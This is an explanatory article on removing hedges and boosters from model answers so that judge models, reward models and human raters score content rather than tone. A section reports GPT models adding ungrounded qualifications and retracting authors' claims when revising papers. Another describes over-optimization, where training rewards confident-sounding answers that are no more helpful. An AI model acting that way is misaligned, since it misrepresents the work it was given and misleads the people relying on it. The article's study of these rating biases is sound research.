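# Detecting and Neutralizing Hedges and Boosters in Model Outputs Before Rating

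## What are hedges and boosters, and why take them out before rating?

Hedges and boosters are words and phrases that show how sure a writer is of a claim. Hedges, such as "might", "I think" and "about", make a claim less certain or less precise, while boosters, such as "definitely" and "clearly", make it more certain. Linguists have studied them since the 1970s and call them epistemic markers. Language models produce them too. Developers train and test these models on ratings of their answers, and those ratings depend on how sure an answer sounds as well as whether it is right. One remedy is to rewrite each answer in neutral wording before rating it.

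The same sentence can take a hedge or a booster. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt in words, uses the example "You misunderstood this paragraph". Adding "I am sure that" at the front boosts it, and changing the verb to "might have misunderstood" hedges it. Without either marker, the sentence is a bare assertion. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) instead use "weakener" for hedge, "strengthener" for booster and "plain statement" for bare assertion.

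Some researchers use short word lists to identify hedges and boosters. The hedge list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains the verbs "seem" and "appear", the modals "might", "could" and "may", adverbs such as "perhaps" and "probably", and the words "unclear" and "uncertain". Its booster list has seven entries, including "obviously" and "undoubtedly". Chatbots use a wider range of expressions. Zhou and colleagues found 76 different boosters and 105 hedges in the answers of nine models from 2023, many of them whole clauses such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer".

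People treat an answer with no hedge or booster much like a confident one. In an experiment by the same team, 25 participants saw hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent 89% of the time when the opening contained a booster, 86% when it contained neither marker, and about 10% when it contained a hedge.

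Markers are also only a loose guide to what the writer knows. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that people hedge to be polite, especially towards a manager or a teacher, and boost to persuade. Markers did carry some information in the 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested. On four-way multiple-choice questions, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time, against 32% for answers with hedges.

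### One answer, four qualifying expressions

Take an invented answer to a question about a bridge:

> I'm fairly confident the bridge opened in about 1932, and it is definitely the longest of its type, though this may depend on how length is measured.

It contains four qualifying expressions with different functions. "I'm fairly confident" describes the speaker's state of mind, not the date. It is also hard to place on the scale from doubt to certainty. Zhou and colleagues had to add a class of "weakened strengtheners" for phrases that fall in between. In their study, 72% of participants relied on an answer that began "I'm fairly confident it's", compared with 96% for "It's definitely".

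The hedge "about" changes what is claimed. If the bridge opened in 1931, "about 1932" is true, but deleting "about" makes it false. Linguists call this kind of hedge an approximator, and one like "I think" a shield. "Definitely" is a booster, and deleting it makes the sentence less emphatic without changing the claim that the bridge ranks first.

The remaining expression, "may", is part of a caveat about measurement. Deleting only that word and fixing the grammar would turn the caveat into a claim that the ranking does depend on the method of measuring, which is more than the speaker said. If the whole clause is deleted, the reader no longer learns that the ranking is open to dispute. A program that treated all four expressions alike would therefore damage the answer in two of the four places.

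### Who rates, and what the ratings do

A rater is a person or model that scores or compares answers. Human raters are often paid annotators. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes two ways they do this. Annotators either give each answer an absolute score, for instance from 1 to 5, or say which of two answers is better.

A judge model is a language model that does the same work from a prompt. It receives instructions, a question and one or two answers, and writes a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an influential prompt of this kind from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It includes instructions not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it, but none about how confident the answer sounds.

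A reward model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number instead of text. Developers train it on preference ratings and then use its scores to train another model.

Developers collect pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and they fit the reward model so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b equals σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons. If hedged answers lose somewhat more often than equally correct unhedged ones, the reward model learns to give "I'm not sure" a lower score because that fits the data better.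 In the last stage, the model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely. These include any wording that raises the score, whether or not it made the answer better. Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful as an example of this failure, known as over-optimization.

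*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested scored high-confidence answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found that all five reward models it tested penalized expressed uncertainty, including one that had led a public ranking of reward models.

Human raters are probably swayed by tone partly because checking a fact takes more work than judging a tone. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, compared with the researchers' own careful annotations, which they admit are not strictly unbiased. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common sources of error in preference data. It suggests fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval grounding, which ties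 the answer to documents found by a search. These remedies help the rater learn what is true, while neutralizing only removes a misleading cue.

### The pipeline

Neutralizing an answer means rewriting it so that its hedges and boosters no longer show how sure the model sounded. A system that does this before rating has five steps, shown here on the bridge answer.

1. The model answers the question, and the system stores the answer unchanged.
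2. A detector marks the spans of text that express doubt or certainty. Here it should return "I'm fairly confident", "about", "definitely" and "may".
3. A rewriter edits those spans. A careful one drops "I'm fairly confident" and "definitely" and keeps the other two: "The bridge opened in about 1932, and it is the longest of its type, though this may depend on how length is measured."
4. A checker compares the two texts and looks for claims that have changed. If the rewriter had also dropped "about", the checker should reject the edit, because the new text commits the model to one exact year.
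5. The rater sees the edited text and scores it.

The edited text exists for the rater. The user may still receive the original answer from the first step, markers included.

Published work already includes versions of several of these steps, mostly for other purposes. For detection, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a small Gemini model to extract the epistemic markers from each sentence of an answer, then prompts it again to merge markers that are essentially the same in form. The paper studies the markers but does not remove them.

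*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of whether a person or an AI contributed the ideas in a peer review, uses a rewriter similar to the one in the third step. Its first prompt instructs a model to preserve the full critique while removing, among other things, modal hedges, emphatic adjectives and the first person. A second prompt reduces each sentence to its core observation in 12 to 18 words, so that a reader can judge only the intellectual content. In that prompt's own example, a recommendation that the authors add ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributed) becomes a statement that the paper has none. Losing the recommendation may be acceptable when the question is who had the idea, but not when a rater has to judge the advice.

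The closest precedent for rewriting outputs before rating them is *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own answers. The researchers had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the answers of two competing models in one common style and then repeated the judging. In one comparison, the self-preference score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. The common style was "attractive" in that comparison and "humorous" in another, and neither style is neutral. The rewriting presumably helped because it gave both answers the same style, whatever that style was. Some self-preference remained, and the researchers suggest that the content of the answers may account for part of it.

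### The aim in notation

An answer consists of its content, which is the set of claims it makes, and its markers, which are its hedges and boosters. The complaint about current ratings is that two answers with the same content can get different ratings because their markers differ. Neutralizing replaces the markers in every answer with the same standard wording, so the ratings can vary only with content.

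An experimenter can test a rater for this dependence by holding c fixed and varying m. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does so with 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in neutral, boosted and hedged versions, and counts how often adding the markers flips a judge model's verdict on correctness. Each flip means that r(c, m) differs from r(c, m₀), so a judge that met the standard would never flip.

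The notation hides two difficulties. The first is separating c from m. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* defines epistemic markers as expressions that don't affect the truth of the answer, which separates the two clearly. But linguists use "hedge" more broadly. In the bridge answer, "about" is a hedge but belongs to c, as does the caveat with "may". Only "I'm fairly confident" and "definitely" belong to m. If a rewriter mistakes part of c for m and changes it, the rating becomes r(c′, m₀), an accurate score for a different answer from the one the model gave.

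The other difficulty is choosing m₀. It will usually be the bare assertion, which readers take as confident, so neutralizing makes every answer sound equally and fairly confident. This need not matter when raters compare two answers. Suppose markers simply add a bonus or a penalty, so that r(c, m) = q(c) + b(m), where q is the quality of the content and b is the effect of the markers. Both neutralized answers then include the same b(m₀), which cancels when we subtract one rating from the other, leaving the difference in quality, q(c₁) − q(c₂).

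But the size of the effect probably depends on whether the answer is right. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone hides errors, which would help wrong answers more than right ones. If 1932 is the wrong decade for the bridge, deleting "I'm fairly confident" may make a rater less inclined to check the date and so raise the answer's rating.

Fein and colleagues want the rating to depend on m. Their ideal reward model ranks a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last, and no function of c alone can produce that order. If training uses r(c, m₀) as the reward for the original answer, the model gains nothing by adding "definitely" to a guess, but it also gains nothing by admitting that it is guessing.

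## How much do hedges and boosters change the rating an answer gets?

The effect depends heavily on who rates the answer and whether they know the right one. In some experiments, a hedge doesn't measurably change the rating. In others, it makes a judge model reject almost half of the correct answers that it accepts when they are worded plainly. In one recent study, paragraphs lost points when an editor removed their qualifications.

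### Human raters without an answer key

In 2023 Hosking and colleagues had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language, and some prompts had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked each answer for seven kinds of error, a second gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves.

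The more assertive the answers were, the more factual errors the researchers found and the fewer the crowdworkers reported. The researchers found errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers, 20.3% of those in the default tone and 24.6% of the assertive ones. The crowdworkers reported errors in 7.1%, 4.3% and 2.2%, respectively. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 answers were spread over five settings, with only about 60 in each.

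The instructions also changed much more than the hedges and boosters. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Under the cautious instruction, one model responded to a request for a sloe gin recipe by writing that it knew little about sloe gin and explaining ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, although the error comparison excludes them. The experiment measured the effect of a whole style of writing, and a neutralizer that edits only hedges and boosters would presumably undo only part of that effect.

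Assertiveness ratings correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive wording raised the scores or good answers came across as assertive. The third group of crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people may well call an answer persuasive because they think it is good. Training on human preferences may also make answers sound more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had no such training. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways too.

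Experiments on users, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, have found effects in the same direction. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language. But deciding whether to rely on an answer is a different task from scoring it, and a user who sees "I'm not sure" and looks the answer up is behaving sensibly.

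### Judge models with an answer key

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* isolates the markers much better. In its benchmark, EMBER, the judge model also sees a reference answer. GPT-4o made the boosted and hedged versions by inserting one of the 20 most common boosters or one of the 20 most common hedges from Zhou and colleagues' collection. It was told to change nothing else. People then checked the results and corrected about 2%.

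The table gives each judge's accuracy on answers that GPT-4 had written, 844 of them correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge model | Correct answers accepted: plain / boosted / hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain / boosted / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 90.1% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 61.6% / 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 94.4% / 91.8% | 67.9% / 73.7% / 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% / 77.9% / 77.4% | 85.3% / 91.1% / 89.8% |
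| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 91.4% / 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 91.2% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 83.3% / 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five judges stricter with both right and wrong answers, and made GPT-4-turbo slightly more lenient. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers in plain wording but 73.7% with hedges, a drop of 19 points. On answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, its drop was only 6.6 points, so the larger figure should not be treated as typical of the model. Most judges accepted slightly fewer correct answers with a booster than without one.

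About one in ten of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and another 4% were "I don't know". A judge could reasonably treat "I don't know" followed by the right name as a refusal. Part of the drop may therefore come from this contradiction rather than from a general penalty for uncertainty.

EMBER also has 823 pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. GPT-4o picked the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the right answer had a hedge, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. When both answers had hedges, both judges were about as accurate as when neither did, which is what neutralizing relies on. Individual verdicts were less stable. Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of them, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Giving both answers the same kind of wording therefore removed the systematic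 disadvantage but left a good deal of noise.

Marker bias can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone. Warning the judge about markers, or having it reason before answering, reduced the bias in the benchmark but did not remove it. All five judges are now old models, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in current judges.

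### Why an answer key matters for people

The same researchers gave 100 of the factual answers to nine people, with three people rating each version. Accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on boosted ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. Each version received 300 judgments, so the 0.3-point difference is one judgment. The raters agreed with each other less on hedged answers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for the plain version and 0.68 for the hedged one. Hedging may have made a few answers harder to judge, but average accuracy barely changed.

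This seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, whose crowdworkers missed errors because of tone. Both results can be true because the tasks were very different. The nine raters had the correct answer on the screen and instructions not to search for anything. They only had to decide whether one name or date matched another, and a hedge like "I'm not sure" doesn't affect whether they match.

The crowdworkers had no reference answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. They had to check both texts for seven kinds of error in that time, so they couldn't look up every claim, and an assertive tone probably makes a claim seem less in need of checking. They also read whole texts written in a cautious or assertive style, while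 the nine raters saw short answers with one added phrase.

People who compare open-ended answers for preference data usually have no reference answer, so the crowdworkers' ratings are the better guide to how they would rate. None of the studies above showed raters the same open-ended answer with and without hedges and boosters and left them to check the facts on their own.

An answer key does not protect a judge model in the same way. GPT-4o rejected correct answers that contained a hedge even though it was given the reference answer.

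### Confident and cautious versions of research papers

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models on 504 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each submission and was told not to change any claims, results or numbers. Automatic checks found the content largely intact. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

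The cautious versions differed more from the originals than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters, and the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. The main comparison is therefore between a heavily hedged paper and one that sounds only a little more confident than usual.

All six reviewer models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the cautious one higher for 27%, a ratio of 1.3. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 40% against 6%, a reported ratio of 7.0. These ratios leave out ties, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both versions the same score for 54% of papers. Its average score was 4.6 for the confident version and 4.2 for the cautious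 one.

The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the typical variation when the same model reviews the same paper twice, but it occurs around the acceptance threshold, which the researchers set at 4.5, so it can change whether a paper is accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. All six models also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so the tone affected their ratings of the science as well as the prose.

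To separate the effects of the two kinds of marker, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited one kind at a time and repeated the reviews with three of the models. Each cell below shows the percentage of papers whose edited version scored higher, then the percentage whose edited version scored lower.

| Edit | Change per 1,000 words | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
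| Add hedges to the confident version | hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
| Remove boosters from the confident version | boosters from 3.2 to 1.4 | 14 / 15 | 14 / 23 | 28 / 31 |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | boosters from 0.8 to 2.9 | 7 / 21 | 12 / 23 | 22 / 37 |

Adding hedges lowered the scores of all three models, while removing boosters had a statistically significant effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The edits were of very different sizes, adding 6.3 hedges per 1,000 words but removing only 1.8 boosters, so these results don't directly compare the effect of one hedge with that of one booster. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, dividing the net preference by the number of markers gives about 5 percentage points per marker in both cases. For GPT-5.5, the effect per marker is still much larger for hedges. This calculation is crude because it assumes that each extra marker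 has the same effect. Hedges have a larger total effect because a cautious text contains so many of them, but whether a single hedge has a larger effect than a single booster seems to vary by model.

Adding boosters to the cautious version lowered its scores, so the boosters did not make up for the hedges. One possible reason is that the edits used word lists and simple rules, which may have put some boosters next to hedges and produced sentences that sound both sure and unsure.

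Scores for the unedited papers suggest the same asymmetry. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the originals higher than the confident versions (5.29 against 4.74 for Gemini). The rewriting also removed every reference to an appendix, so tone may not be the reason they preferred the originals. Neutralizing a text can likewise lower its score for reasons unrelated to its hedges and boosters, so a fair comparison requires putting every answer through the same rewriter.

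### When deleting qualifications lowers the score

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that reviewer models can reward caution. They asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Recent GPT versions often narrowed or questioned the papers' claims without support in the material they were given, which the researchers call defensive writing. They counted three kinds of ungrounded qualification: statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the source does not raise, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings".

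When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra's revisions contained 0.94 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.5, 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.04 for the authors' own paragraphs. GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims. In one paper, for example, the authors explained a result by saying that simpler datasets make the important words easier to find. GPT-6-astra wrote instead that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

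The wording of the request strongly affected how many qualifications the models added. None of the twelve models added any when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, GPT-6-astra added qualifications at about 80% of its peer-review level, and it added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. In another test, models reviewed and then revised their own paragraphs. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6-astra also added the most ungrounded qualifications when it wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results.

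A qualification with no support in one paragraph may still be right, so two doctoral students checked a sample against the full papers. Both students considered 18 of GPT-6-astra's changes to be retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both thought the paper supported.

The added qualifications did worse. The students judged 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. They disagreed on the other 5. A "redundant" qualification here is true enough but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the original had already limited the claim.

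Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored the revised paragraphs from 1 to 10. Versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall than versions that were only polished, depending on which model wrote them. Those versions differ in many ways, so Liao and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.7, delete only the ungrounded qualifications. Across 144 pairs, the overall score fell by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. The judges now criticized the paragraphs for making broad claims or not discussing limitations.

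Human readers found GPT-6-astra's paragraphs harder to read when they addressed reviewers' concerns, although the judge models had given these versions higher marks for clarity. Four doctoral students read 20 of the paragraphs, each in either the polished version or the one that addressed reviewers' concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the second version lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). The authors also seemed less certain to them, at 3.38 out of 5 against 4.35. Four readers cannot represent readers in general, and they did not score the paragraphs' quality, but the gap is a reason not to treat judge scores as a measure of what people find clear.

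### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

Reviewer models penalized added hedges in one study and the removal of qualifications in the other. The studies had no reviewer model in common, so some of the difference could come from the models, but the texts and tasks also differed in important ways.

The most obvious difference is in what the researchers changed. The cautious papers contained single words and short phrases such as "appears", "tend to" and "attempt to", which weaken a claim without giving a reason. Grok 4.7 deleted whole clauses and sentences, many of which named something specific that the evidence could not settle. For example, a reviewer can count a sentence saying that an experiment did not separate input length from other features of the data as a sign of careful analysis, because it makes a specific claim. The "appears" in "This appears to work" adds no such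 claim. Some of the deleted phrases were also vague, so the distinction is not exact.

The scoring criteria may explain part of the result for qualifications. Liao and colleagues defined soundness as whether claims were "supported by and appropriately matched to the evidence the paragraph presents". A judge that follows this rule and sees only one paragraph should reward a claim that stays within that paragraph's evidence, even if the full paper supports a stronger one. Reviewers who read the whole paper can find the missing support or limitations in other sections.

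Criteria do less to explain the preference for confident papers. Reviewers in that study were told not to give the benefit of the doubt to "vague or unconvincing sections", which might have counted against hedged prose. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed those instructions and the review criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred the confident version by 8.8 to 1 on a sample of 126 papers.

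Trimming also shortened the paragraphs, by 17% to 23% on average depending on the writer. Among the third of pairs that lost the fewest words (2% to 15%), the overall score fell by 0.41. Among the third that lost the most, it fell by 1.24. Lost content could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for qualifications, because the paragraphs that lost the most words probably had the most qualifications to lose. Deleting the same number of other words would have helped to separate the two explanations. Length is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the score fell by 0.41 even after light trimming.

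The kind of wording seems to be the best explanation. Reviewer models appear to lower a text's rating when it sounds unsure and raise it when it states its limits, whether or not the reader needs to know them. An experiment could test this directly by putting both kinds of caution into the same papers and using the same reviewers.

### Removing only one kind of marker

Removing only boosters would leave the main problem, the penalty on hedged answers, fully in place. Boosted answers might even gain, because most of the older judges in EMBER slightly preferred a plain answer to a boosted one. That gain would widen the rating gap between a model that expresses doubt and one that never does.

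Removing only hedges would address the larger measured effect, and the remaining boosters would give answers little advantage with most of the judge models above. The drawback is that human raters may check a wrong answer less once its hedge is removed, as in the bridge example.

The change in rating also depends on what the system counts as a hedge. If it deletes whole qualifying sentences along with words like "perhaps", it could lower a careful answer's rating by most of a point with judges like those Liao and colleagues used. Some of that drop would be fair, since most of the qualifications in their sample were redundant. But 16 of the 60 were warranted, and deleting those makes the answer worse.

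A developer also can't correct for removing only hedges or only boosters by adding a constant to the scores afterwards, because the same edit can raise one answer's score and lower another's, depending on which markers remain. Boosters lowered the scores of papers full of hedges, but removing boosters from confident papers lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

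## Which qualifying words can be removed without changing the claim?

A neutralizer can safely delete an expression if the answer would be true in the same circumstances without it. By this test, it can usually delete "definitely" but not "about". Linguists have classified qualifying words for other purposes, but none of their classes matches the set of words a neutralizer can safely delete.

The test is to compare the sentence with and without the expression, repairing the grammar where necessary, and look for a situation in which one version is true and the other false. The situations should differ in facts about the subject of the answer, not about the speaker. Read literally, "I think the bridge opened in 1932" is true whenever the speaker believes it, even if the bridge opened in 1950. But a user who asks when the bridge opened wants to know the date, so the speaker's belief doesn't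 count in the test.

Deleting a qualifying word is usually a worse error when it adds a claim than when it only loses information, because a rater may mark the answer wrong for something the model did not say. Deleting "very" from "The bridge is very long" only loses information, since the original sentence already implies that the bridge is long. Deleting "about" from "about 1932", as in the earlier example, adds the claim that the year was exactly 1932.

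### Words that adjust a category or a quantity

In *Hedges*, the linguist George Lakoff (1973) used the term "hedges" for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He wanted a logic for vague concepts, in which a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. He roughly estimated that an American man who is 5 feet 9 inches is "tall" to degree 0.55 and "very tall" to degree 0.2. A man of any height is at least as "tall" as he is "very tall", so "very tall" implies "tall".

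Deleting "sort of" can make a false sentence true. Lakoff judged "A chicken is sort of a bird" true or close to true, but "A robin is sort of a bird" false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. Deleting "technically" also changes the claim. In Lakoff's example, Richard Nixon was technically a Quaker but not strictly speaking one, because he met the definition without holding the views typical of Quakers. Lakoff suggested comparing a word's truth conditions with and without various hedges to find the components of its meaning. The deletion test uses the same comparison to check whether a hedge can be removed without changing the claim.

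His list includes "very", "really" and "especially", which intensify a claim, as well as "roughly" and "almost". It does not include "I think", "perhaps" or "might". A neutralizer built on this list would edit many words that are part of the claim and miss most of the phrases that make a chatbot sound unsure.

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, distinguished two kinds of hedge, approximators and shields. They analysed conversations between physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit, where much of the uncertainty concerned the medicine itself. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the term's history, gives their two main examples. In "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is an approximator because it changes the description of the feet. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield because it weakens the speaker's commitment to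 the description without changing it.

Gribanova and Gaidukova's *Hedging in different types of discourse* applies the scheme's four subtypes to interviews and political speeches. Approximators are either adaptors, which indicate how well a term fits ("somewhat"), or rounders, which give a range around a figure ("about"). Shields are either plausibility shields, which express the speaker's own doubt ("I think"), or attribution shields, which pass responsibility for the claim to someone else ("according to her doctor").

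The linguist John Skelton called the main division "sustainable only in the abstract" because he thought it described sentences on the page rather than language in use. The Viadrina survey agrees with him, on the ground that both kinds of hedge make a statement easier for the listener to accept. That objection matters less when deleting words, because removing only one of the two kinds changes the claim. But which kind a word belongs to can depend on how it is used. In "I sort of think it was 1932", "sort of" weakens "think" rather than the date.

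### Words that show commitment

A chatbot's answer also contains boosters, which Prince and colleagues' scheme leaves out. The linguist Janet Holmes studied hedges and boosters together in 1990 to see whether men and women used them differently. According to the Viadrina survey, she found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than uncertainty. Chatbots use polite hedges like these too. In "You might want to check the date", "might" makes the suggestion polite and doesn't express probability. Deleting it gives "You want to check the date", which sounds odd as advice.

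Ken Hyland treats hedges and boosters in academic prose as signs of how committed a writer is to a claim. Akbas and Hardman (2018), in *Strengthening or Weakening Claims in Academic Knowledge Construction*, used this idea to compare 90 discussion sections from master's dissertations by British and Turkish students. They quote Hyland's description of a hedging writer as "not prepared to personally guarantee the proposition". They count an expression as a marker if removing or replacing it would probably change how confident the writer sounds. In their example, a student wrote that a study "found" something. Replacing the verb with "suggested" or "indicated" would turn the boosted claim into a hedged one.

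A neutralizer should apply this confidence test as well as the truth test, deleting an expression only if doing so changes how sure the answer sounds but not what it claims. "I think" meets both conditions. In the *Hedged testimony* example "The corgi splooted, I think", the last two words weaken the speaker's backing for the statement that the dog lay down with its legs stretched out. "The study found that" meets only the first condition. It makes the writer sound confident, but it also attributes the conclusion to a particular study, and deleting it would turn that conclusion into an assertion of fact. Replacing "found" with "suggested" would also change the meaning, because it makes the evidence sound weaker than the writer said it was.

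*Metadiscourse in academic writing* (Pearson and Abdollahzadeh, 2023) reviews 370 studies of the language writers use to guide readers and show where they stand. Many of the studies used Hyland's 2005 model, which groups hedges and boosters with attitude markers, mentions of the writer, and devices that address the reader. Hyland puts references to sources in a separate group, for organizing the text. Two older schemes, by Vande Kopple and by Crismore and colleagues, place references to sources next to hedges, and Prince and colleagues' scheme makes them a type of shield. Whether a detector flags "according to the 2019 trial" may therefore depend on which scheme its developers followed.

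Pearson and Abdollahzadeh compare five such schemes and note that all were developed on English academic texts. Academic writers rarely say they cannot give a definitive answer, whereas the models that Zhou and colleagues studied often did. Longer lists would help somewhat, but the Viadrina survey concludes that no clear-cut list of hedges is possible, because almost any expression can serve as one in the right context, including "one" in "one solution is".

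### Classes for separating facts from possibilities

Computer scientists needed categories of uncertainty so that programs collecting facts from biomedical papers would not record hypotheses as results. Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012) defined five such classes in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*. The second column gives their examples, and the third shows what happens when an editor deletes the expression.

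| Class | Example | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic: the facts known so far do not settle it | It may be raining. | It is raining. |
| Doxastic: someone believes it | He believes that the Earth is flat. | The Earth is flat. |
| Condition: it depends on something else | If it rains, we'll stay in. | We'll stay in. |
| Investigation: someone is studying it | We examined the role of NF-kappa B in protein activation. | NF-kappa B has a role in protein activation. |
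| Dynamic: duty, ability, wish or plan | I have to go. | I go. |

Every deletion in the table changes the claim, or at least arguably does. This isn't a flaw in the scheme, because a program that collects facts can skip uncertain sentences instead of rewriting them. But the scheme has no class for boosters, and its doxastic class includes "think" and "believe" whatever their grammatical subject. Removing "I think" from "I think the Earth is round" keeps the claim, but removing "He believes that" from "He believes that the Earth is flat" turns a report of someone's belief into a claim about the Earth.

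Szarvas and colleagues labelled four of the five classes, omitting the dynamic one, in 43,352 sentences from biomedical papers, Wikipedia and news. They found 9,546 uncertain expressions, of which 62% were epistemic. The most common epistemic word was "may", with 1,508 uses, though "may" is dynamic when it gives permission, as in "Now you may open the door". In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024), Dalal, Valentino and colleagues counted hedges in the explanations that GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models gave for wrong answers. Epistemic hedges were again the most common type. Those models are old, but if newer ones are similar, the deletion test gives its least certain results on the most common class.

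Text can express doubt without a hedge word. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, point to statements of a study's limitations, of variable findings, and of conclusions that do not generalize. In an answer that dates a bridge, "The company's records for those years are missing" gives the reader a reason not to rely on the date. A neutralizer should leave that sentence in because it is also a claim about the records.

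Ningrum and colleagues also separate the writer's own doubt from doubt the writer reports from earlier work. In a model's output, "Historians are unsure when the bridge opened" may be a confident claim about what historians think, and deleting the doubt would misreport their view.

### Genuine and performed hesitancy

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) sorts expressions of uncertainty by whether they give the reader any basis for the doubt. Genuine markers tie a claim to evidence or give it a definite strength, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy". Performed markers sound cautious without showing what is uncertain or why. Some are stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Others mention a condition or viewpoint without specifying it, such as "From a certain perspective".

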